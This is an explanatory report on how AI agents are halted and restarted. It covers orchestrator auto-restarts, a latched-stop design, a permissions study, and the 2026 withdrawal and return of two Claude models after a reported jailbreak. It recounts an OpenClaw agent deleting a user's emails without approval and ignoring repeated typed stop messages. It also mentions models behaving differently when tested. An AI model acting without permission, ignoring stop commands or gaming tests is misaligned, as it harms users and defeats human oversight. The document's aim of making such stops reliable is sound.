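After a kill switch on Nasdaq's options market, a broker's program can't resume trading on its own. But much of the software that runs AI agents automatically restarts programs that have stopped, often within seconds and without human approval. Engineers call software that starts, monitors and restarts other programs an orchestrator. They designed orchestrators for ordinary programs such as web servers, which usually stop because they have crashed.

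### Restarts after a crash

Kubernetes is one of the most widely used orchestrators. An operator gives it a record of what should be running, and it continually compares that record with what is running and corrects any difference. It runs each program in a container, which packages the program with the files it needs, and groups related containers into a pod. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the default policy is to restart a container whenever it terminates, even if the program finished normally. A Deployment, the usual arrangement for a service that should always be available, allows no other policy.

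After a first crash, Kubernetes restarts the container immediately. If the crashes continue, it waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and so on up to five minutes. If a program crashed every time it started, Kubernetes would restart it about fifteen times in the first hour.

Suppose an employee ends the payment agent's process because the agent is overpaying suppliers. If the agent runs in a Deployment, Kubernetes starts it again. Deleting the pod doesn't help, because Kubernetes creates a near-identical replacement. The employee has to change the Deployment's record, for instance by setting the number of copies to zero. The agent then stays stopped until a person or program changes the record back.

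On many Linux computers, a program called systemd starts and supervises the others. It restarts programs less readily than Kubernetes does. According to its manual, systemd restarts a program automatically only if someone has configured it to, and never after an operator has stopped the program with systemd's stop command. But the manual recommends configuring long-running services to restart after failures, which by default happens after a tenth of a second. A service configured this way also restarts if an operator in a hurry forcibly kills its process instead of using the stop command. A service set to start with the computer also starts again after a reboot, even if someone had stopped it beforehand.

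These defaults make sense for a crash. If a web server runs out of memory, restarting it clears the memory, and most users never notice. The cause is often temporary, and nobody wanted the server to stop. In a safety halt, somebody has decided that the program should not be running. The process has ended in both cases, so an orchestrator can't distinguish them unless someone records the decision to halt in a place the orchestrator checks.

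Kubernetes and systemd can both restart a program that stops responding, but these automatic health checks don't show whether the program is doing the right thing. An agent that pays the same invoice forty times would pass them if it kept responding promptly.

### Restarts from schedules, saved progress and retries

Many agents run on a schedule, and Kubernetes lets an operator suspend a scheduled job. According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, runs that fall due during the suspension count as missed, and when the operator lifts it, the missed jobs start immediately unless the job has a starting deadline. Lifting the suspension can therefore start a job, which the machinery rule forbids. If a payment job with no deadline is due at 6 p.m. and the company suspends it from 5 p.m. until 9 a.m. the next day, it runs at 9 a.m., possibly while staff are still discussing what went wrong. With a one-hour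 deadline, Kubernetes would skip that run because it was fifteen hours late. Suspending a job also doesn't stop runs that have already started, so it can't serve as the emergency stop.

Desktop agents have a similar feature. Willison (2026) quotes a notice from Anthropic about Cowork, its agent for general tasks. If the computer is asleep when a task is due, Cowork skips the task and runs it automatically once the computer wakes. Shutting a laptop to keep an agent from starting its next task may therefore only postpone the task.

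Other systems preserve a program's progress through durable execution, recording the result of each step as it finishes. After a crash, the system typically runs the program again from the beginning but supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the finished steps. A ten-step job that crashed during step seven therefore resumes at step seven. This saves work after a power cut, but after a safety halt it returns the agent to the situation that made somebody halt it. The recorded results may include the model's own earlier outputs, so the replay can restore a bad decision, which the agent then carries out.

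Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes a feature that lets agents automatically continue a round of work after an interruption. Developers can set it not to resume work that was interrupted more than a few minutes ago. This keeps an agent from acting on a stale request, but the age of an interruption does not indicate whether it is safe to continue.

Stock exchanges call their trading halts "circuit breakers", and software engineers use the same name for a component that sits between a program and a service it calls. After a set number of failed calls, the component blocks further calls for perhaps thirty seconds, then lets one through as a trial. If the trial succeeds, normal traffic resumes. This gives an overloaded service time to recover, and nobody has to restore the traffic by hand.

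For the payment agent, the trial call would be a real payment. Its success would show that the bank was accepting payments, but not that the agent was making the right ones. The breaker also responds only to errors, so an agent that completes the wrong action without an error never trips it.

### The OpenClaw email deletions

In February 2026 an AI agent used by Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, carried out an action it should not have taken. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run agents on their own computers and connect them to their accounts. Bengio and colleagues, whose report lists Yue as a contributor, describe OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

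Yue asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had safely tried this for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger. In posts that Willison reproduces, Yue explained that its size triggered compaction, in which the agent's program shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model to take in. Compaction removed the instruction to wait.

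The agent began moving old emails to the trash in bulk. Yue was away from the computer, a Mac mini, and messaged the agent from her phone. At 6 p.m. she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. She had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

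Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. The commands in Yue's screenshot moved emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some.

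A typed message differs from an emergency stop because it passes through the software that the user wants to stop. OpenClaw already recognised some phrases as stop commands. Release notes from just after the incident (OpenClaw, 2026) list more, including "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that". Yue had typed both, which suggests that the developers were responding to her case. An emergency stop button works however someone hits it, but a stop phrase still has to be the whole message. A frightened person may add a few words, as Yue did in her second attempt.

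### What happens when OpenClaw starts again

Ending the process also stopped being a reliable way to halt an agent, at least under some settings that OpenClaw has since documented. OpenClaw's agents depend on a gateway, a program that runs continuously and connects them to models, messages and tools. For Linux, OpenClaw's *Gateway runbook* gives a sample configuration in which systemd restarts the gateway five seconds after it exits, unless someone stopped it with systemd's stop command. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, eligible work interrupted by a restart resumes automatically, and this recovery is "always on".

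One version of the recovery page also covers forced kills. A few seconds after the gateway starts, OpenClaw sends each interrupted agent a message telling it to continue from the existing transcript. With both features in place, a mass deletion could resume within a minute of the user killing the gateway. In Yue's case the transcript no longer contained the instruction to wait, so an agent continuing from it would have had the same fault. The version she was running in February may not have had these features.

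A differently worded version of the page describes a somewhat better restart, in which OpenClaw doesn't replay the old work but prompts the agent to inspect the current state before continuing. That could prevent a repeated action, but it leaves the judgement to the agent that somebody has just halted. OpenClaw also has something like a held stop for infrastructure failures. If its recovery attempts run out, it may quarantine the affected session until a person inspects or replaces it. A session that someone halts deliberately should have at least the same protection.

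The documentation is unclear about whether unfinished work resumes after an ordinary stop. In the version that prompts the agent to inspect the current state, the gateway records unfinished work when someone stops it and resumes that work at the next start. But according to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, an ordinary stop doesn't schedule any recovery. Operators should check in advance which is true of their version.

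On a Mac, OpenClaw's gateway starts again after a reboot if it was stopped in the ordinary way. Stopping it with the "--disable" option keeps it off, even through a reboot, until someone explicitly starts it. This is close to a latch, but it lacks a separate reset because the same command ends the held stop and starts the gateway, which may also resume the agents' old work.

OpenClaw also lets an agent on a Mac restart the gateway by running a command, but it blocks a stop command issued the same way and prompts the user to issue it from outside. An agent may have good reason to restart the gateway after changing a setting, but it should have no part in the decision to restart after an emergency.

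### A latched stop for an agent

A company could build the four steps of the machinery rule into its agent's surroundings. For the payment agent, the sequence might run as follows:

1. An employee presses one control, which writes a stop record in a database that the agent can't change. The orchestrator, the scheduler and the program that sends payments all check this record before they act. If they can't read it, they treat the agent as stopped, just as a broken wire stops the press.
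2. The bank revokes the agent's access. Revocation has to end sessions that are already open as well as prevent new ones, or the agent may keep working on its old connection.
3. The orchestrator ends the agent and every sub-agent it has started, and the scheduler holds all their jobs. Runs that fall due during the halt are cancelled by the scheduler, so they can't all start on release.
4. Staff copy the logs, the conversation, the agent's saved memory and its latest checkpoint to a place where nobody can alter them.
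5. Staff find out what happened to each pending action by checking the bank's records as well as the agent's.
6. A named person resets the stop and records the cause, the repair and the evidence for both. The reset clears the stop record and does nothing else.
7. The bank issues fresh credentials, with limits suited to a trial period. Any forgotten copy of the agent still holds the old ones, which no longer work.
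8. Someone gives a separate start command. The orchestrator ignores any start command from before the reset.

The stop record works only if every program checks it. Revoking the agent's bank access works even if a program ignores the record, because the bank enforces it, but this protects only the bank account. If the agent can also send email, the stop record has to cover email, or the email provider must revoke access too.

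Staff need to preserve the evidence early, because routine cleanup can destroy it. Kubernetes deletes a pod's temporary storage along with the pod, and by default it keeps only one failed run of a scheduled job. If an employee cleans up before copying the files, investigators may be unable to work out what the agent did.

A reset should apply to only one stop. If two employees have halted the agent for different reasons, each stop needs its own reset, as with the two buttons on the press. An approval left over from last month's incident must not clear today's stop. For much the same reason, ISO 13849-1 has the controller respond to the release of a reset button, so that it ignores a button that has jammed.

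The person who resets the stop should see the bank's records before doing so, and may also give the start command. The agent should not be able to reset the stop or give the start command. Its account should have no permission to change the stop record, issue credentials or start programs on the orchestrator. The same restrictions should apply to its sub-agents and to any other agent that takes instructions from it.

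Under this arrangement, if someone presses the control by mistake, payments wait until a person with the right permission is available, perhaps until Monday. The company can limit delays by using the latched stop only when a person or a safety limit has halted the agent. After a crash, the orchestrator would still restart the agent automatically, unless a stop record was in force.

### Who can bring about a restart

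Writing a rule that an agent may not restart itself is easier than knowing whether the permissions enforce it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring what agents and the people around them can do, alone or together. The method is useful for checking who has the power to restart an agent. The paper does not test how agents behave when they lack permission to restart, or how often they would try.

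Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file or changing a password, and looked for the smallest groups of participants that could cause each one. The group has one member if an agent can delete a file by itself, and two if a user has to approve the deletion. They did this for 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The table gives some of the results.

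| Configuration | Outcomes the agent can achieve alone | Outcomes that need another participant | Outcomes nobody can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Codex, second model approves | 318 | 279 | 2 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 523 |

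Full Access only raised the number of outcomes Codex could reach from 597 to 599, but it removed the second participant from 279 of them. The names of the settings are also a poor guide to what an agent can do. Plan mode sharply limited Gemini CLI, but OpenCode could reach exactly the same outcomes in Plan mode as in Build mode.

A few of the 599 outcomes concern restarting, including resuming a stopped process, starting a stopped cloud computer, replacing a faulty run of a service with a healthy one, and setting up a service to recover within ten seconds of a crash. Codex could achieve all of these alone in Full Access. This shows that Full Access adds no second participant when the agent's account already has the necessary permissions. It doesn't show that a halted agent could restart itself, because Chen and colleagues granted those permissions beforehand and used test services.

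They also scored each participant by averaging over all 599 outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the participant can achieve it alone and as a half if it needs one other. When the user approves requests, Codex can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with one other participant, so it scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. Any sub-agent that inherits its permissions also scores 0.764, because it has the same power and doesn't need the other agents to agree. If a company halts the main agent but leaves these sub-agents running, agents with the same power are still at work.

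The company needs to know who can cause a restart more than it needs an average across outcomes. It should list every group that could get the payment agent running again after a halt. The agent should not be in any of these groups, and if the company wants two people to agree to a restart, no group should have only one member. An auditor can miss a route, so if the smallest group found has two members, the true minimum may be lower.

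The count also treats every approver as a real check. Chen and colleagues point out that people accept most of the permission prompts they see, which is the same habituation that affected train drivers. A second model can also approve requests, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### A payment run halted halfway

Suppose the agent is paying 100 invoices of $1,000 each when an employee halts it. The bank has confirmed 60 payments. The agent has sent five more without receiving a confirmation, and 35 are still in its queue. The bank carried out three of those five payments and never received the other two requests, but the agent has no record of either outcome. In total, 63 of the 100 suppliers have been paid.

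The agent's last checkpoint dates from just after the 50th payment. If the company resumes from it, the agent treats 50 invoices as unpaid and pays them all. But ten of those invoices had already been paid and confirmed after the checkpoint, and three of the five unconfirmed payments had also gone through, so the agent pays 13 suppliers twice.

Replaying from a step-by-step log does better. The system skips the 60 confirmed payments because the log holds their results. It resends the five that were in progress, which have no logged result, and duplicates three of them. Restarting with no memory of the earlier run is worst, because the agent pays all 100 invoices.

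| Method | Payments sent after the restart | Suppliers paid twice | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the checkpoint | 50 | 13 | $13,000 |
| Replay from the log | 40 | 3 | $3,000 |
| Start clean | 100 | 63 | $63,000 |
| Start clean with a list checked against the bank's records | 37 | 0 | $0 |

Ignoring the five unconfirmed payments would also be wrong, because two suppliers would go unpaid. The sender can't tell a lost request from a lost confirmation. Cloudflare's recovery feature marks any action that has no recorded result so that the model doesn't silently repeat it, but somebody still has to find out whether the action took effect.

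Unique request identifiers can prevent the duplicates. Before sending a payment, the agent's program creates and saves an identifier based on the invoice, such as "invoice 4711, payment 1". The bank records each identifier it processes. If it receives the same one again, it returns the original result and moves no money. The company could then safely resend all five unconfirmed payments, and the bank would recognise three as already processed and carry out the other two. Every supplier would be paid exactly once under any of the methods in the table.

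Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The Kubernetes documentation advises making scheduled jobs idempotent, because Kubernetes can occasionally start two copies of the same job even when nothing has gone wrong.

Identifiers work only if a repeated request carries the same one as the original. If the agent starts clean and makes up new identifiers, the bank treats the requests as 100 new payments and again pays 63 suppliers twice. It's safer for conventional software to derive the identifier from the invoice than for the model to write it. The bank must also keep identifiers for longer than the halt lasts. If it keeps them for 24 hours and the agent is down for three days, the bank can no longer use them to recognize repeated requests when the agent restarts.

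Identifiers also don't show whether a payment is correct. If the agent was halted for sending money to the wrong accounts, the 35 queued payments may be wrong too, and the identifiers would only prevent them from being sent twice. Staff should discard that queue and have the repaired agent, or a person, prepare it again from the invoices. They should also check the 60 confirmed payments, though the company will have to recover any mistaken ones by other means.

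### When the fault returns with the agent

A company could follow the whole sequence correctly and still restart an agent that repeats the behavior that led to the halt. The latch, the reset and the fresh credentials control when the agent runs and what it can reach, but they don't repair it. An engineer can usually remove and inspect a worn machine part, but an agent's fault may lie in its model, saved memory or instructions, which are harder to inspect.

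The location matters because each kind of restart preserves different things. Continuing from a checkpoint keeps the agent's memory, while starting clean removes it but loads the same instructions into the same model. Kubernetes has a feature that restarts every container in a pod to return it to a fresh state, but it preserves the pod's storage. A memory file kept there would survive, which the operator may not expect.

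Tests can help locate the fault. Staff can run a copy of the agent in a closed test environment, with a simulated bank, and give it the memory, instructions and invoices from the time of the halt. If the unrepaired copy doesn't misbehave, the test hasn't reproduced the problem, and a pass by the repaired version proves little. Once the fault appears, staff can replace one element at a time. If the agent behaves properly with an empty memory and badly once staff restore the old one, the memory is probably at fault, or at least necessary for the fault to appear.

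One clean run doesn't show that a fault is gone, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the fault appears in one run out of twenty, a faulty agent has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of passing a test of ten runs. The test would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the test conditions match the real ones.

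Yue's experience shows how the second assumption can fail. Her agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. More runs on it would have made her more confident without testing whether the instruction to wait survived compaction. A useful test would have used an inbox as large as the real one and checked for the instruction afterward. An even better repair would put the requirement outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it, in a program that blocks any deletion the user has not confirmed.

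The company should test the stop as well as the agent. Staff can halt the test copy in the middle of a payment run, reboot the computer and check that the agent stays stopped. They can give a start command before resetting the stop and check that it has no effect, then reset the stop and check that the agent remains idle. Each way of stopping the agent needs a separate test, because one that works may hide the failure of another, as happened at Salem.

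Bengio and colleagues warn that a capable model may recognize when it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it does in use. Even many clean results from a simulated bank are therefore weaker evidence about such a model.

The company should therefore limit the first real payments after a restart to an amount it can afford to lose. The bank could restrict the new credentials to existing suppliers and a total of $5,000. The agent would pay five of the 37 outstanding invoices, and an employee would check those payments against the bank's records before anyone raised the limit. If the repair hadn't fixed the fault, the bank's limit would cap the loss at $5,000. That cap would hold even if nobody had found the cause or the agent behaved differently than it had in the tests.

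## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The company with the payment agent can decide when to trust the agent again, as long as its bank agrees, but in June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to wait for the US government. An order from the Commerce Department led it to withdraw its two newest models from every customer on 12 June, and the public got one of them back on 1 July. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in News Times, 2026) described the order as the most significant US intervention yet in an AI company's operations.

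### Release and withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme.

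At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, which applied "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It left its other models running.

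Lutnick had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the department notify one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. The government did not publish the directive, and Perez describes it as unpublished, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called it novel to treat a model, or remote access to one, as an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued over the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle whether the Commerce Department had the power it used.

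### The dispute over the bypass

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's position from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's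 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic published its objections the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can stop every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

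Anthropic later tested other models on the Amazon findings, and every one, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep this particular capability from attackers. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, and the government has not published a test of its own.

Even so, the halt wasn't clearly wrong. An emergency stop shouldn't have to wait for certainty, and on 12 June officials didn't have the two weeks of analysis that came later. A small bypass can also be the first sign of a bigger one. But a stopped press loses a factory some output, while this halt took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic. The more disruptive a halt is, the harder it is to defend on thin evidence, and the more it matters how quickly someone can check that evidence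 and end the halt.

### The new classifier

The order may have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control covering foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily.

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

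Anthropic mentions no change to the model. In machinery terms, the company had put a better guard around the same machine, and the evidence needed was about the guard.

The 99% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it has other defences, including monitoring for patterns of misuse. The figure also covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how the classifier handles variations nobody has tried yet. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

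### How the government judged the fix

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. The public account of its findings comes from Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The verdict is an odd basis for a restart. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it doesn't explain why the model had to be off the market on 29 June but could return on 1 July. The reason isn't clear from public information. CAISI may have found a difference that Anthropic's summary leaves out, or the classifier may have mattered less than the company's promises to the government or the evidence that weaker models could do the same things.

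In July Jeffrey Kessler answered questions about the order before a House committee. He heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told members that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and argued that a letter of this kind didn't need such a review.

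CAISI did the testing and Lutnick signed the letters that imposed and lifted the controls, so it is fairly clear who decided. It is unknown what CAISI had to find before Lutnick would sign. The government never published the evidence behind the halt, the test results, the score a fix had to reach, or the list of organisations it later cleared to use Mythos 5.

Four members of Congress from both parties had asked for much of this while the models were still off. In a letter of 18 June, they asked Lutnick what criteria would lead him to end the licence requirement or restore public access, how long the decision would take, and who in the administration would make it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested answers by 26 June. One of the four was Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

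### Two models, two sets of terms

On 26 June Lutnick instead sent Anthropic a second letter. He had determined that there were "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these partners, all American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

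This arrangement avoided the problem that had made Anthropic switch off everything, which was that it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. The company could check whether an organisation was on a list, and the exemption covered the foreign employees of every listed organisation.

The model with the weaker safeguards came back first because the government relied on controlling who could use it rather than on the classifiers. Semafor reported that the government had also been concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. If that report is right, some of the talks were about a problem that no classifier could fix.

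On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The next day Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide on its own website and apps, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as soon as possible. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved American organisations. S&P Global later described the order as only partially reversed, while Anthropic reported that the controls had been fully lifted. Both descriptions may be fair, because the licence requirement had ended but Anthropic was still working with the government on letting other organisations use Mythos 5.

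Perez sees this as a staged return that depended on evidence, but the stages did little to test the repair. When a bank puts a low limit on a repaired payment agent, it can discover that the fault remains while the damage is still small. Letting vetted defenders use Mythos 5 for four days could reveal almost nothing about whether a stranger could get past Fable 5's new classifier, because Mythos 5 had different safeguards and the defenders had little reason to attack them. A better trial would have opened Fable 5 first to a small share of the public, or to researchers whom Anthropic paid to break it. Anthropic did launch a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, but it was for use once Fable 5 was available.

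### The reset and the start

The four steps of the machinery rule fit these events fairly well. The withdrawal on 12 June was the stop. The licence requirement kept the stop in place, and because the requirement had no end date, it worked like a latch rather than a stock market's timer. Lifting the controls on 30 June was the reset. It permitted Anthropic to offer Fable 5 again but didn't oblige it to, and no user could reach the model until Anthropic turned it back on. This was the start command, and it came from a different party than the reset did.

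The separation had some practical value because Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 off for longer if its engineers had found a fault in the new classifier. It isn't known whether anyone used the hours between the two acts for a last check, and the company had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

A latched stop button keeps the whole machine off for every user, whereas Lutnick's order blocked only foreign access. The service stopped for everyone because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. With a way to verify nationality, the company could have restarted the service for Americans on 13 June without asking anyone and without repairing the bypass.

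The reset was also conditional, whereas a worker who resets a press can't make the reset depend on how the factory will run its next press. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), who saw the letter of 30 June, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Four days earlier he had kept the power to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

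Some continuing conditions, such as a promise to report new jailbreaks, make sense for a system whose weaknesses come to light only in use. Promises about future models are further from the original fault, and they raise the worry that an official could keep a product off the market until its maker agreed to something else. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the administration and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute over military use of Claude. Without criteria set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a condition is meant for safety or as a bargaining demand.

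A factory worker can find out the conditions for resetting a machine before anyone stops it. On 12 June Anthropic could follow a procedure to apply for a licence, but it had no statement of what the application had to show to succeed.

### What the FAA published about the 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX helps test the complaint that the government published no criteria. When the US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the plane, its emergency order didn't list the work needed before it could fly again, because investigators had not yet found the cause of the crashes. At that point, Boeing knew little more about the specific conditions for return than Anthropic did on 12 June.

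Boeing did, however, know the general standard its changes would have to meet, because the FAA's certification rules for large passenger aircraft were public long before the crashes. AI developers have no equivalent rules.

The bigger difference came before the return. In August 2020 the FAA published a draft airworthiness directive, a legally binding list of work, and gave the public 45 days to comment. It issued the final version on 18 November 2020, the same day it rescinded the grounding order. Before a MAX could fly passengers again, its airline had to:

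- install new flight-control software, which compares the readings of two sensors where the old version had relied on one
- install new software for the cockpit displays
- add revised procedures to the flight manual
- reroute some of the wiring that controls the tail
- test the sensors
- make a flight without passengers to check the aircraft.

Pilots also needed new training, and the FAA kept the job of certifying each newly built MAX instead of delegating it to Boeing.

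| | Boeing 737 MAX | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 13 March 2019 | 12 June 2026 |
| Safety standard already public | Aircraft certification rules | None for AI models |
| Conditions published before the return | Draft in August 2020, with 45 days for comment | None |
| Permission to return | 18 November 2020 | 26 June for Mythos 5 at listed organisations, 30 June for both models |
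| Back in service | 29 December 2020 (first US passenger flight) | 1 July (Fable 5) |
| Time from halt to full permission | 20 months | 18 days |

As with Fable 5, permission to restart and the restart itself were separate steps. After the order was rescinded, each airline still had to do the work and then choose to fly, and the first American passengers boarded almost six weeks later.

Airlines could tell from the directive what they had to do, and pilots' unions, foreign regulators and relatives of the people who died could read the draft and object that it was too weak. The same requirement applied to every airline, and any aircraft that had undergone the work met it. An organisation that wanted Mythos 5 in late June, however, had to be on Lutnick's list, and the criteria for inclusion weren't public.

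It is unfair to fault the government for having no specific conditions ready on 12 June, since the FAA had none on the day it grounded the MAX. The criticism is much stronger for 30 June. By then officials knew enough to decide that the fix was good enough, so they could have explained what "good enough" meant, but they didn't do so then or later.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The government had a reason for silence that the FAA mostly lacked. A description of a jailbreak can help an attacker, perhaps against several companies' models at once, and even a precise pass mark might help someone decide how many attempts to make. Describing a flaw in an aircraft doesn't help anyone crash one from the ground.

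The Commerce Department also had a reason to avoid the FAA's procedure. The 45-day comment period on the draft directive alone would have lasted more than twice as long as the whole halt. For Anthropic's customers, a private decision after 18 days was probably better than a public one after several months. A department spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the process to Semafor partly by citing its speed. Private letters are not unusual in export control. Just Security notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

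Fixed criteria can also be wrong. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. A threshold set in haste might have allowed a dangerous model to return or kept a harmless one withdrawn, and officials might have felt bound by it.

These are good arguments for withholding the prompts that Amazon's researchers used and for skipping a long consultation, but weaker ones for withholding everything. The department could have announced that the reported technique must fail in a given share of attempts, that CAISI would run the tests, and that Lutnick would decide within a week of the results. An attacker would have learned very little from that. The FAA similarly published the work it required but withheld many of Boeing's technical documents as commercial secrets. A passengers' group sued for the documents, and a federal appeals court upheld the FAA's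 decision in 2023.

Mayer Brown suggests one way to do this under existing law. Once the department has identified which technical features of a model concern it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the export control list, so that every developer could see the threshold. That would take some time but would only have to be done once.

Anthropic has proposed its own criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

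Amazon's technique shows both the use and the limits of such a scale. If it amounted to asking the model to fix the flaws in some code, it was probably easy to discover and use, which would raise its score. But if Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, the technique gave the user no new capability. Sacks, who thought the technique could make a cyber weapon work, would presumably have scored it high on that measure. A published scale wouldn't have ended the disagreement, but it would have shown that the two sides differed mainly over one question of fact, which CAISI could have tested in the first few days. Since AI companies are writing this scale, someone independent should check that it isn't too lenient.

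### The framework that remains secret

Ten days before the halt, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government new models before release. Perez notes that the order doesn't specify who may halt a model already in use. Kessler nonetheless told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path set out in the order.

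According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework around the start of August, but the administration declined to make it public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption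 for classified national security information.

Those seven pages may or may not cover how a model returns after a halt. Developers that take part in the framework may have seen them, but the customers who lost Fable 5 overnight have not, and have no way to judge how long another halt might last or what would end it.

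## Halts and resumptions that OpenAI and Anthropic decided themselves

Anthropic could not bring Fable 5 back until the Commerce Department lifted its order. Later that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each halted some of their training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

### The tests that resumed on 7 July

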